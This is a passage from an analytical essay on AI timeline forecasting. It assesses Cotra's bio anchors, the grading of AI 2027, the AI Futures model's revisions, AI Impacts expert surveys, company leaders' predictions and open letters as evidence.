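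| Evolution | All nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that all six anchors are far too low. The three "horizon" anchors assume that the model would do about as much computation per second as a brain. They differ in how much experience it takes to tell whether a small change to the model was an improvement, which Cotra considered the largest source of uncertainty.

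For the second question, Cotra assumed that training methods would double in efficiency every two to three years and that the price of computation would halve every two and a half years. Cotra also assumed that spending on the largest training run would double every two years after 2025, up to 1% of the largest country's GDP. These assumptions gave an 8% chance of transformative AI before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. The median was 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision.

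### Why Cotra's date now looks too late

Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) revisits the report using a 2025 report card by John Crox, which compared the inputs of Cotra's model and a later version by Tom Davidson with data from Epoch AI. Both models projected that effective compute (the amount of computation multiplied by the efficiency of the methods) would grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it grew about 10.7-fold a year.

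A simplified calculation shows how much the growth rate matters. Training GPT-3, the leading model of 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP, and the medium-horizon anchor is 300 billion times as much. Growth of 3.6 times a year would reach the anchor in about 21 years, in 2041, while growth of 10.7 times a year would reach it in 11 years, in 2031. Cotra's own median was later than 2041 partly because the report limited how far spending could rise and prices could fall.

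Most of the error came from underestimating how fast training methods would become more efficient. Cotra expected a gain of about 30% a year, but efficiency tripled every year. Cotra's estimate relied mainly on one study of image recognition, in which the computation needed to match a 2012 program had halved every 16 months, a gain of 68% a year. Cotra lowered this figure, reasoning that researchers improve faster on a narrow task with a clear benchmark than they would on transformative AI. Later research found that efficiency improves much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and matching a 2012 program was an easy one. Cotra had warned that this input had received the least research.

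Alexander is too generous in concluding that nearly everything in the model except the efficiency estimate was right, and that correcting that estimate alone would have made the forecast very close. Transformative AI has not arrived, so nobody knows which anchor is right. He calls the corrected forecast close because it gives 2030, which matches what many forecasters now expect. He also says that the different horizons hardly affect the result, but the short and long anchors differ by a factor of 100,000, which is nine years of growth at Cotra's rate and nearly five at the actual one.

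Some critics had noticed early that the efficiency estimate was weak. The blogger Nostalgebraist complained that the model looked complicated but depended on one or two inputs, and mentioned in passing that the efficiency estimate came from a single paper. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, guessed that efficiency would rise faster than Cotra expected. He also objected that the model used single values where it should have used ranges, which made its forecast overconfident. The model put less than a 10% chance on dates as early as today's typical forecast.

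Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, rejected the whole forecasting method. He expected AI to arrive sooner, because if existing methods would take until the 2050s, researchers would probably find better ones first. Alexander thinks Yudkowsky was right about the timing, but that existing methods produced results sooner than expected and new ones weren't needed. That depends on whether the reasoning models of 2024, which work through a problem at length before answering, count as a new method. Alexander considers them too small a change to count.

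Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422* quotes another objection, from the reader David Schneider-Joseph. Cotra estimated that the machine learning of 2020 was about 300 times less efficient than the brain, partly by comparing other inventions with nature, such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Most of these comparisons would have given much the same answer in 2000 or 2040, although at Cotra's own rate of progress, methods become about 190 times more efficient in 20 years. This makes the estimate a poor starting point for a forecast that depends on the date.

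A commenter on Astral Codex Ten suggested a less technical explanation, that Cotra might have been under social pressure to arrive at a respectable date. If Cotra had got the efficiency estimate right, some other input might have shifted to keep the date the same. Alexander replied that Cotra had little choice, because only one suitable study existed. Even its unadjusted figure would have given a date that was much too late (about 2037 in the simplified calculation above). The commenter answered that Cotra's 2022 revision to about 2040 came from changes to several other parts of the model, so there had been plenty of room for choice. Nobody can settle this from the report alone. Modelers could reduce the suspicion by committing to their inputs, and their reasons for them, before they calculate the date.

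### AI 2027 and its grades

A scenario is a model in the form of a story. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a fictional company, OpenBrain, that automates its own programming and then builds superintelligence during 2027. The story has two endings, one in which people slow the technology down and one in which they race ahead. The scenario draws on trends, wargames and expert feedback, and was published with a separate mathematical model of when AI would automate coding.

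The title misled many people about the forecast. The most likely single year was 2027, but the median dates were later. Someone can give 2027 a 20% chance, more than any other year, and still think the event will probably come after 2027.

AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) describes a way to learn from such a scenario before it ends. The forecaster lays out a detailed path and later checks whether events are roughly following it. If they are, the forecaster estimates how fast events are moving compared with the scenario and shifts the remaining dates to match. A pace of 1 means events are on schedule, and 0.5 means they take twice as long.

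For example, in the scenario, the leading company was worth $500 billion in June 2025, two months after publication. OpenAI reached that value by October, six months after publication, roughly a third of the predicted pace. But its annualised revenue reached about $20 billion by the end of the year, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. On SWE-bench Verified, the test of real programming problems, the best score by the middle of the year was 74.5%, while the scenario predicted a rise from 72% to 85%.

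The forecast of METR's time horizon received two grades because the project had mistakenly published a graph with a curve that did not match its own model. Horizons were growing at 1.04 times the pace of a central curve from the model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the steeper curve on the graph. The first figure is the right one for judging the model. The second is a fair way to judge the public forecast, because readers in 2025 saw the curve on the graph.

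The project estimated overall progress at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace by grouping the predictions by subject and averaging the groups. Averaging the 15 predictions separately gives 75%, and their median is 84%, but seven of the 15 are about computing power. The project prefers the grouped average because it considers what AI can do more important than how much hardware companies own. This choice is sensible, but it changes the result by as much as a year of new evidence might.

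The project also judged that most of its descriptions of 2025 were on schedule, including its account of AI agents that impressed people in demonstrations but often failed in practice. It had expected the leading company to be three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but estimates that the actual lead was at most two months. The forecasters graded these predictions themselves, and some predictions were worded too loosely to grade clearly. One reader gave a B or B-minus to the prediction that companies would update models "frequently", because the scenario did not define the word.

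A pace of 65% can't show whether the scenario's central claim is right, which is that AI will speed up AI research so much that progress explodes. Someone who expected fast growth in revenue and benchmark scores, but no explosion, could have made almost the same predictions for 2025, so the likelihood ratio between the two views is close to 1. The most directly relevant prediction, of how much AI already speeds up research, was behind schedule, mainly because the project had lowered its estimate of the speed-up at the scenario's start. One reader also pointed out that there were hardly any good measurements of the speed-up.

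### The AI Futures Model

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (December 2025) replaced the model behind AI 2027. It divides future AI development into three stages. The first ends with the Automated Coder, an AI system that can replace all of a company's programmers. The second ends with the Superhuman AI Researcher, which is also as good as the best human at choosing experiments and learning from them. In the third, such systems improve themselves, possibly very quickly. Some of the model's numbers come from data, and the rest are, in its creators' words, "intuitive guesses".

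With Eli Lifland's median settings, the old model forecast a superhuman coder in January 2027, and the new one forecasts it for December 2031. New evidence explains only a small part of this five-year delay. About two years came from assuming that AI speeds up AI research less. The old model had assumed that discoveries don't get harder to make as the easy ones run out, and a bug had exaggerated how much early systems would help. Another year came from taking into account that experiments need computing power as well as researchers. Slower projected growth in computing power and staff added about a year, and so did revised estimates, mostly for the time-horizon trend.

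The five-year change also gives some indication of the error to expect. The forecasters were experienced and had published their model for others to inspect, yet fixing its assumptions moved the date much further than a year of evidence did. Lifland had partly allowed for such error in 2025 by choosing a personal median of 2030 when the old model gave late 2028.

People disagree most about whether time horizons will grow faster than exponentially. The project argues that AI systems will eventually outperform people on tasks of any length, so the horizon must become infinite at some date, which an exponential curve never does. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings take a total of 40 months (4 / 0.1).

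On such a curve, the present level of AI has surprisingly little effect on the forecast date. Starting from a one-hour horizon, it takes about 27 months to reach a working year of 2,000 hours. Starting from one minute, it takes 33 months, so a system that is 60 times less capable by this measure is only six months behind. With steady four-month doublings, it would be two years behind. Forecasts that use such a curve therefore depend heavily on the assumption that each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, and less on data about today's systems than readers might think.

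The project's argument shows that the curve must bend upwards at some point if AI will eventually beat people at everything, but not that the bend has begun. Daniel Kokotajlo reported that switching his own settings to steady exponential growth moved the forecast date for the Automated Coder from 2029 to 2034, or to 2030 if he also assumed the faster doubling time of recent years. The forecasters put the model online so that anyone can make such changes.

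The model also leaves out some events that could dominate the result. One Astral Codex Ten commenter complained that forecasts like these ignore the possibility of a collapse in AI investment. Alexander guessed that a crash would delay progress by only a year or two, because Google or another rich company would buy the data centers cheaply and continue the work. Another commenter replied that investors might also stop paying for new chip factories, and then the supply of computing power would stop accelerating.

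### A year of revisions

The project updated its forecasts repeatedly during 2026, each time towards earlier dates.

| Update | Main reason | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2026 | New model | Automated Coder: late 2029 (Kokotajlo), early 2032 (Lifland) |
| April | Faster time horizons, more useful coding agents | Automated Coder: mid-2028 (Kokotajlo), mid-2030 (Lifland) |
| August | Two new methods, using coding speed and revenue | Slightly earlier |
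| November | METR's study of Anthropic | Superhuman AI Researcher: likely in 2027 (all forecasters) |

Some of the changes in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) followed from data showing that time horizons were doubling faster than Kokotajlo and Lifland had assumed. Other changes were based on judgment. For example, Kokotajlo lowered the 80% time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him so much. At a doubling time of four months, that change alone brings his forecast date for an Automated Coder forward by about six months.

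By August the forecasters wanted to rely less on time horizons, since nobody knew which horizon an Automated Coder would need. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) preferred coding uplift, which is how many times faster programmers work with AI than without it. They assumed that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median settings were an uplift of 2 at the time, a doubling of uplift minus one every five months, and an uplift of 20 for the Automated Coder. Uplift minus one then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the Automated Coder in May 2028.

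Because this method is simple, its weak points are easy to find. If programmers were only 1.2 times as fast, near the top of the range METR found in a trial, reaching 20 times would take a year longer. If the doubling time were three and a half months, roughly what surveys of Anthropic's employees suggest, it would take six months less. So the most valuable evidence would be good measurements of uplift, repeated every few months.

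Kokotajlo was struck that the three methods independently gave basically the same answer. But the same person chose the uncertain settings for all of them, and the forecasters admit they may have unconsciously leaned towards their existing views. They tried not to look at the results while choosing, although Lifland did look at some. The agreement is reassuring, but it is much weaker evidence than agreement between three separate teams would be.

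The August update also regraded AI 2027 and put actual progress at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. This isn't directly comparable with February's 65%, because the project dropped some older predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025. SWE-bench Verified had been one of the worst misses, so part of the apparent acceleration may come from removing it.

The November change was much larger. METR had guessed that AI caused around 80% of the recent doubling in Anthropic's pace of progress. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, concluded from this guess that AI's contribution to the pace of progress was five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. They all now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, unless people deliberately slow development. Kokotajlo, who had expected the fastest progress among them, had previously put the chance of one arriving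 before 2029 at only 50%.

Unlike the 2025 grades, METR's evidence bears directly on the scenario's central claim, but it is imprecise and concerns only one company. If AI accounts for 80% of a doubling in pace, it multiplies the pace by about 1.7 (2 to the power of 0.8). Applying the same calculation to METR's range of 1.3 to 3 for the total speed-up gives 1.2 to 2.4.

In December 2025 Lifland had given the Automated Coder, an easier milestone, about a 10% chance by mid-2027. Moving from 10% to more than 50% takes evidence with a combined likelihood ratio of at least nine. A year of surprisingly fast progress could provide that much evidence. Still, when a better model moves forecast dates five years later and new data then moves them several years earlier, the forecasts are much less stable than their medians suggest, so the range of dates deserves more weight than the latest median.

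### What detail adds and costs

In 2021, before ChatGPT existed, Kokotajlo wrote a scenario called "What 2026 Looks Like". According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, someone who missed the date could take it for a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the next four years. Alexander, who wrote that assessment, also co-wrote AI 2027, so he isn't a neutral judge, and he gives an overall impression without scoring each claim. The scenario's technical forecasts held up better than its political ones, such as a wave of AI-written propaganda that had not arrived by 2025.

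AI 2027 has a similar record so far. In August 2026 the project found that its chapter on the automation of coding in early 2026 was nearly right, but that the next chapter, in which the Chinese government combines the country's AI projects, appeared to be wrong. The largest error among the graded numbers was in the forecast of public attention to AI. A forecaster can extend trends in technical progress, but a political event may depend on a few people's decisions.

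Detail makes a scenario easier to check. Suppose a scenario contains 15 independent predictions, each assigned an 80% chance of coming true. If those probabilities are right, about 12 should come true. If a rival forecast assigned each prediction only a 60% chance, 12 successes and three failures would favor the scenario's probabilities over the rival's by about four to one. A single vague prediction could not provide that much evidence. Predictions that tend to succeed or fail together, like the seven about computing power, provide less evidence than independent ones.

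But detail also makes the whole story less probable. The chance that all 15 predictions come true is only 3.5%, although each is likely. Readers often think a detailed story is more probable, because names, dates and causes make it easier to imagine than a bare claim. Rating a detailed story as more probable than one of its own parts is called the conjunction fallacy. Kokotajlo and colleagues acknowledge that AI 2027 depicts only one of many possible futures. Finding a wrong detail therefore refutes very little, unless the main conclusion depends on it.

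### Multiplying a chain of steps

Sceptics often estimate a forecast's probability by listing everything that must happen first, giving each step a probability, and multiplying. For example, a forecast that AI will double the rate of economic growth by 2040 might require five steps. If someone gives each step a 60% chance and the steps are independent, the forecast has a probability of 0.6⁵, or about 8%.

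Now suppose the steps share a cause. There is an even chance AI turns out to be easy to improve and use, in which case each step has a 90% chance. Otherwise each has a 30% chance. Each step on its own still has a 60% chance, but the probability that all five happen is the average of 0.9⁵ and 0.3⁵, or about 30%. The table gives each step's probability given that the earlier steps have happened.

| Step | Independent steps | Steps with a shared cause |
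|---|---|---|
| AI can do most office work | 60% | 60% |
| It costs less than human workers | 60% | 75% |
| Governments allow its wide use | 60% | 84% |
| Companies reorganise around it | 60% | 88% |
| Growth doubles as a result | 60% | 89% |
| All five | 8% | 30% |

Each success makes the later steps more likely, because it is evidence that AI is easy to improve and use. People who multiply 60% five times forget to raise the later probabilities to reflect this. A success can also make a later step less likely. If AI took over office work very quickly, frightened governments might restrict it, which would lower the probability of the third step.

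The forecaster also chooses the number of steps. Splitting each step in two and giving all ten halves 60% lowers the forecast to 0.6%. Each half would need about 77% to leave the forecast unchanged, but people seldom raise their numbers enough. A list of steps may also leave out other routes to the same outcome. For example, AI might double growth through scientific discoveries without doing most office work.

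Joe Carlsmith estimated a 5% chance of existential catastrophe from AI by multiplying the probabilities of a series of steps. He judged how likely each step was given the earlier ones, which is the right method, and later raised the estimate. Such judgments are hard to make. To judge the fifth step, a forecaster has to imagine a world in which four surprising things have already happened, and can easily answer for today's world instead. Estimating the final outcome directly is a useful check, because if the two answers are far apart, at least one needs more thought.

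People who expect disaster can overestimate its probability by listing many ways for it to happen and treating them as independent. Five independent routes, each with a 20% chance of leading to disaster, give a 67% chance that at least one does. But if all five depend on the same condition, such as developers being unable to control their systems' goals, they may tend to happen together. In the extreme case, where either all five happen or none do, the chance of disaster is only 20%.

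## What experts say in surveys and in public

Many inputs to these models are guesses by people who work on AI, and news reports often quote such people directly instead of citing the models. For example, Chivers (September 2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* that Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, saw a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term".

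An expert's public statement about a risk, such as Christiano's, shows what the expert is willing to say. It is evidence about the risk itself only if the expert would have been less likely to say it had the risk been negligible. That depends on whether the expert has learned from earlier forecasts, what they know that others don't, where they got their opinion and what they stand to gain.

### When an expert's opinion is informative

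People learn to forecast well when they quickly find out whether they were right. A weather forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain sees the next day whether it rained, and does this hundreds of times a year. AI researchers get quick feedback on their experiments but hardly any on their forecasts of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). Those who expected HLMI by 2000 know they were wrong, but most of the others don't yet know whether they were right. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) warn in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that the researchers they surveyed are experts in AI, not in forecasting.

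An expert's opinion is stronger evidence when it draws on information the reader doesn't have. Employees of AI companies can use models before the public does, and this advantage may grow. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes interviews with 25 leading researchers in the summer of 2025. Seventeen of them expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve the best systems for coding and research for internal use. Professors would then have to judge progress from older models. The academics in the group were already more sceptical of explosive growth than the company researchers. The company researchers may have known something the academics didn't, but people who expect explosive growth are also more likely to take a job at an AI company.

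Whether experts formed their views independently matters most when many of them agree. Suppose someone gives a forecast a 10% chance, or odds of 1:9, and thinks each expert is twice as likely to endorse it if it is true as if it is false. Ten independent endorsements multiply the odds by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, which raises the probability to 99%. If all ten experts are repeating the same report, their endorsements only double the odds, which raises the probability to 18%.

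In most groups of experts, errors are partly correlated. When experts give numbers, such as dates, and their errors have a correlation of r, the average of n answers is about as reliable as the average of n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. If r is 0.5, ten experts are equivalent to about 1.8 independent ones, and a thousand are equivalent to about 2.0.

The warnings of September 2026 are an example of testimony that isn't independent. Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) presents nine warnings and reports that Coxon's prompted others from people at Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI. The others may have held these views for years, so the timing doesn't show that they copied Coxon. But the warnings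 come from people at a handful of companies who have probably read much of the same research, so the nine together are much weaker evidence than nine independent warnings would be.

Coxon also wrote that executives express fears in private that they tone down for the press. If so, their public statements understate how worried they are, and an anonymous survey could check this.

### The AI Impacts surveys

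The big advantage of a survey over a collection of public statements is that the organisers choose whom to ask. In 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, surveyed researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. In 2023 it wrote to everyone it could reach from six conferences and journals, about 20,000 people, and 2,778 replied. According to its *FAQ*, AI Impacts paid participants and did not mention risk in the invitation.

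Some respondents gave the years by which they expected a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). Others gave the chance of HLMI within periods such as 10, 20 and 50 years. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's three answers, averaged the curves, and found the year when the average reached 50%. That year was 2060 in the 2022 survey and 2047 in the 2023 survey. The corresponding year for full automation of labor moved from 2164 to 2116.

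Each of these dates is the year when respondents' average probability of HLMI reaches 50%. People often call it a median, but it is not the middle respondent's answer. Suppose six out of ten researchers give HLMI a 60% chance of arriving by 2040 and the other four give it 10%. Most of them think HLMI will probably arrive by 2040, but the average is only 40%, so the survey would report a later date. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that the headline year can also change with analysts' judgment calls about how to fit a curve to each respondent's answers and how to combine the curves.

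The form of the question made a bigger difference. Researchers asked for the year by which high-level machine intelligence would reach a given probability put a 50% chance 17 years away, while those asked for its probability by a given year put a 50% chance 34 years away. AI Impacts weights the two forms equally and has kept its questions almost identical, so question form can't explain the 13-year change between surveys.

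It is unclear what the researchers learned in that year, which included the launches of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Both surveys also asked when AI would manage each of 32 specific tasks. Those dates moved only one year earlier on average, and 11 of them moved later. HLMI requires machines to do every task, so one would expect a 13-year change in its forecast date to show up in at least the harder tasks. The researchers may have changed their general impression of AI much more than their view of what it would be able to do.

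In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, the median respondent put a 5% chance on human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. The median was also 5% among those who had thought little or very little about smarter-than-human machines. This is fairly convincing evidence that the result was not caused by people who worry about AI being keener to answer, as critics often suspect. But the number probably doesn't come from much private knowledge either, since people who had hardly considered the question gave the same median answer.

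The surveys are better evidence of what experts think than of what will happen. One reason AI Impacts gives for running them is to refute the claim that nobody who works in AI takes the danger seriously, and the results do refute it. AI Impacts also says that readers should treat the forecasts as rough estimates. That caveat, which newspapers rarely repeat, answers part of Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint about subjective numbers.

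### Two similar questions, 69 years apart

Survey respondents forecast when machines will be able to do every task (HLMI) and when machines will be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people (full automation of labor). For both questions, respondents were told to consider what would be feasible, not whether anyone would adopt it. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Yet respondents to the 2023 survey gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 and of full automation by 2116.

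Other surveys also found a gap between forecasts for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and for full automation of labor. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reports the 2016 survey, gives forecasts of 45 years for HLMI and 122 years for full automation. In the 2022 survey, the gap was 104 years.

Grace and colleagues don't know the cause but suggest several possibilities. Before the question about full automation, respondents estimated when machines would replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and named an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about real jobs may have reminded them of obstacles. They may also have thought of physical work only when asked about occupations, or have ignored the instruction about adoption. Only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that nothing would seriously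 disrupt science.

Most of the researchers can't have simply reported a date they had already settled on. They seem to have worked out an answer on the spot, and the wording of the question influenced what they considered. A larger survey would not fix this. Sampling error is small with thousands of respondents, but a misleading question biases all their answers in the same direction.

Therefore, neither 2047 nor 2116 is reliable to within a few decades. Adamczewski favors combining the two questions and showing how widely individual answers vary. The early dates are much closer together, with respondents giving a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 and of full automation by 2037. The survey is thus decent evidence that researchers thought very early arrival was possible, but it gives little support to any particular middle date.

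### Mathematics problems solved decades early

A few of the survey's questions already have answers. In December 2024, AI Impacts asked researchers when AI would be able to solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a million-dollar prize. The median answer was about 2054, Todd reports. AI Impacts announced the results in 2026 in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*.

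In September 2026 AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, although Todd notes that formal validation could take several years. By October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. The survey question covered long-standing open problems in general, so the median date was wrong by about 28 years even if the Navier–Stokes solution proves flawed. Under the surveys' definition, a task is feasible once a leading company could get AI to do it within a year, so this one was feasible by October 2025 at the latest.

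A median of 2054 still allows some chance of early success. A respondent who gave a 50% chance by 2054, and thought the chance was the same every year, would have given about a 4% chance by October 2026. Most respondents probably expected the chance to rise as AI improved, so they would have given less than 4%. If the event happened by then, someone who had given it 40% would have assigned at least ten times as much probability to the correct outcome as they did.

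Respondents to the 2023 survey expected such a mathematical solution in 2050, three years after their date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). The order of these dates was a warning sign about the forecasts, because machines that do every task better than people would presumably be better at mathematics too.

Few others did better. Todd, who expected fast progress, had given it a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people who predicted it, in July 2025. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy".

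The missed forecast is strong evidence that published AI researchers underestimated progress in mathematics. It is weaker evidence about progress in work whose results a computer can't check. No similar miss has yet occurred for installing the wiring in a new house, which the 2023 respondents predicted was 17 years away.

Respondents to the AI Impacts survey may also have overrated the difficulty of work like their own. When asked for an occupation that would be among the last to be fully automatable, they most often named computing and mathematical jobs (91 answers, compared with 56 for healthcare). That looks like a poor guess three years later, because AI has made so much progress in programming and mathematical proof.

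### Is human-level AI always 20 years away?

People often dismiss all expert dates for human-level AI on the grounds that experts have always put it about 20 years away. This claim comes largely from Armstrong and Sotala's *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), which collected 95 predictions and found that experts and non-experts alike most often predicted it would arrive in 15 to 25 years.

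Armstrong and Sotala (2012) mistakenly concluded that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced the mistake to a spreadsheet error. Sotala (2016) agreed in a post with the same title, explaining that he had coded the data one way and the codes were then misunderstood. Grace could find the error only because Armstrong and Sotala had published their data.

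The finding about 15 to 25 years still holds, but 95 predictions over several decades is weak evidence, and the sample is unusual. People who expect human-level AI within their own careers have much more reason to publish a prediction than people who think it is a century away. The dataset also appears to count a poll of 67 computer scientists as one prediction.

Polls that put the question to everyone in a group give quite different answers. The definitions of human-level AI vary somewhat between them.

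| Poll | Main answer | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Donald Michie, 1972 | Most said 50 years or more | 50 or more |
| AI@50 conference, 2006 | 41% said more than 50 years, 41% said never | More than 50 |
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 50% chance by 2040 | About 27 |
| AI Impacts, 2016 | 50% chance by 2061 | 45 |
| Follow-up survey, 2019 | 50% chance by 2060 | 41 |
| AI Impacts, 2022 | 50% chance by 2060 | 38 |
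| AI Impacts, 2023 | 50% chance by 2047 | 24 |

The 1972 result is from *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), and the 2019 result is from *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022). In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom describe the 2006 poll, in which only three of the 123 respondents chose 11 to 25 years. They nevertheless repeat the claim that predictions cluster around 25 years "no matter at what point in time one asks".

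Only the 2023 survey falls in the 15-to-25-year range. In the AI Impacts surveys, the predicted wait fell from 45 years to 24, whereas it would have stayed the same if experts always said 20 years. More recent forecasts are often shorter. The median date in the AI Digest's 2025 survey was five years away, and Sarma and colleagues note that some leaders of AI companies expect AGI within one to four years. The majority in Michie's poll were right, since 50 years passed without human-level AI.

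The 20-year pattern describes people who chose to publish a prediction, not experts in general. The newer dates could still be wrong, because researchers could all be changing their forecasts for the same bad reason, such as being impressed by fluent chatbots.

Polls also have selection problems. Müller and Bostrom combined four groups, the largest of which was 72 people from two conferences on AGI and its effects. Their median date was 2040, while that of the 29 respondents from the 100 most-cited AI authors was 2050. On average, the conference group put a 24% chance on an existential catastrophe if HLMI arrives, compared with 8% for the most-cited authors. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) objected that only those 29 of the 170 respondents were leading experts. The objection is fair, but the most-cited authors are not an ideal panel either, because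 they were older than the average academic and few of them had worked on general intelligence.

### Company leaders

The heads of AI companies probably know more than anyone else about what their next models can do. They also need to attract investors, customers and staff, which is easier if powerful AI seems close.

Their employees have some of the same knowledge and the same interest. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared Anthropic's staff with the American public. Among the staff, 91% expect that by 2030 AI will be able to make a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize, as do 39% of US adults. More than half of the staff think AI could handle at least four fifths of their own jobs by then, compared with 5% of US workers.

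Part of this gap probably comes from experience. Among people who use AI at work, 59% of Anthropic's staff and 26% of other Americans say a task takes a quarter of the time or less with AI. But people who expect rapid progress are also more likely to join Anthropic, and many employees would become richer if they were right. The survey can't separate these explanations.

A forecast is weaker evidence when the forecaster benefits from making it whether or not it is true. Suppose a company leader would predict rapid progress 95% of the time if it was coming and 80% of the time if it wasn't, because the prediction helps to raise money either way. The likelihood ratio is 95/80, or about 1.2, so the prediction should barely change anyone's mind. An admission from the same leader that progress would be slow would be much stronger evidence. The leader would say so 5% of the time if rapid progress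 was coming and 20% of the time if it wasn't, a likelihood ratio of four in favor of slow progress.

In March 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks the forecast as missed. However, Anthropic reported in an October 2026 securities filing that its model Claude had written over 90% of the company's code contributions that September.

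Amodei did not limit his forecast to Anthropic, and most people took it to cover programming in general. The filing covers only Anthropic, which has early access to its own models and a strong incentive to use them. If Amodei meant all code, Anthropic's figure can't show that the forecast ever came true. If he meant Anthropic's code, it came true within 18 months, while the longer of his two deadlines was six months.

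Even within Anthropic, a model that writes 90% of the code does less than 90% of the work, because engineers still decide what to build, direct the model and review the results. The filing is still better evidence than an interview, because a company can face legal penalties for misleading investors in a filing.

Todd found that delays of this size were typical. Over 18 months of forecasts, things that company leaders expected in six months usually took between six and 18 months. On that record, the leaders were more accurate than most academics or professional forecasters. AI Forecast Ledger reports a much worse record, with only one success among five settled predictions. The four misses include predictions by Amodei, by Sam Altman about AI agents joining the workforce in 2025, and by Elon Musk about AI smarter than any human by the end of that year. But the ledger chooses the "loudest"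 predictions, and it counts one that comes true a year late as a miss.

Todd's rule would stretch the forecasts of company leaders who expect AGI in one to four years to a range of one to 12 years. Nobody has tested the rule on forecasts that long, and it comes from a period of unusually fast progress. It also only adjusts for lateness, as when a leader's forecast about coding is roughly right but a year off. It can't be used for forecasts of something that may never happen, such as a promise that AI will end poverty.

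Warnings from company leaders are harder to interpret than promises. A warning that AI might kill everyone could frighten off customers and invite regulation, which would make the warning more credible because it would go against the company's interests. But it could also benefit the company by making its product sound powerful or encouraging rules that smaller competitors can't afford to follow. Coxon's warning is easier to trust in this respect because he gave up his job, although someone who resigns publicly may gain attention and influence.

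### Open letters

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In this kind of development, AI systems do much of the work of building their successors.

At least 1,100 people in the industry were willing to sign this request, so concern about the pace of AI development extends beyond outsiders and a few eccentrics. Many of them have a financial interest in their employers' growth, which makes the letter somewhat more informative than a similar one from the industry's critics.

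The letter's 1,100 signatures don't show how common its view is among employees. If 11,000 employees saw the letter, 10% of them signed, but if only 2,200 saw it, half did. Those who didn't sign may have disagreed, worried about their careers, disliked one sentence or never heard of the letter. AI Impacts can report that 15% of the people it contacted for its survey responded, and can compare them with those who didn't, but nobody can do the same for a letter that spreads from colleague to colleague.

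A signature is also a poor guide to what the signer expects. One employee might sign because they think a catastrophe is likely. Another might put the chance at 1% and consider the tools an easy precaution, and a third might mainly be worried about jobs. The letter is good evidence that all three support the policy, but it doesn't contain a forecast that anyone could later check.

Signatures on open letters are rarely independent. People often sign after seeing that a respected colleague has, so the thousandth name adds almost no evidence beyond the first hundred. Organisers of the next letter could easily fix much of this by recording how many people they invite and asking each one, before showing them any names, for a private probability that a clearly defined outcome will happen by a stated date. Answers from people who decline to sign would be just as useful as those from people who sign.

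## How past AI forecasts have scored

Forecasting tournaments collect private probabilities by giving invited people the same carefully worded questions and scoring their answers when the questions resolve. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, traces this research to the 1980s, when the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed that respected analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the cold war was going. As Sarma and colleagues note, a US government tournament from 2011 to 2015 showed that keeping score can identify people who forecast much better than most. These people became known as superforecasters. Their record is considerably worse on AI than on elections or commodity prices.

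### The 2022 tournament

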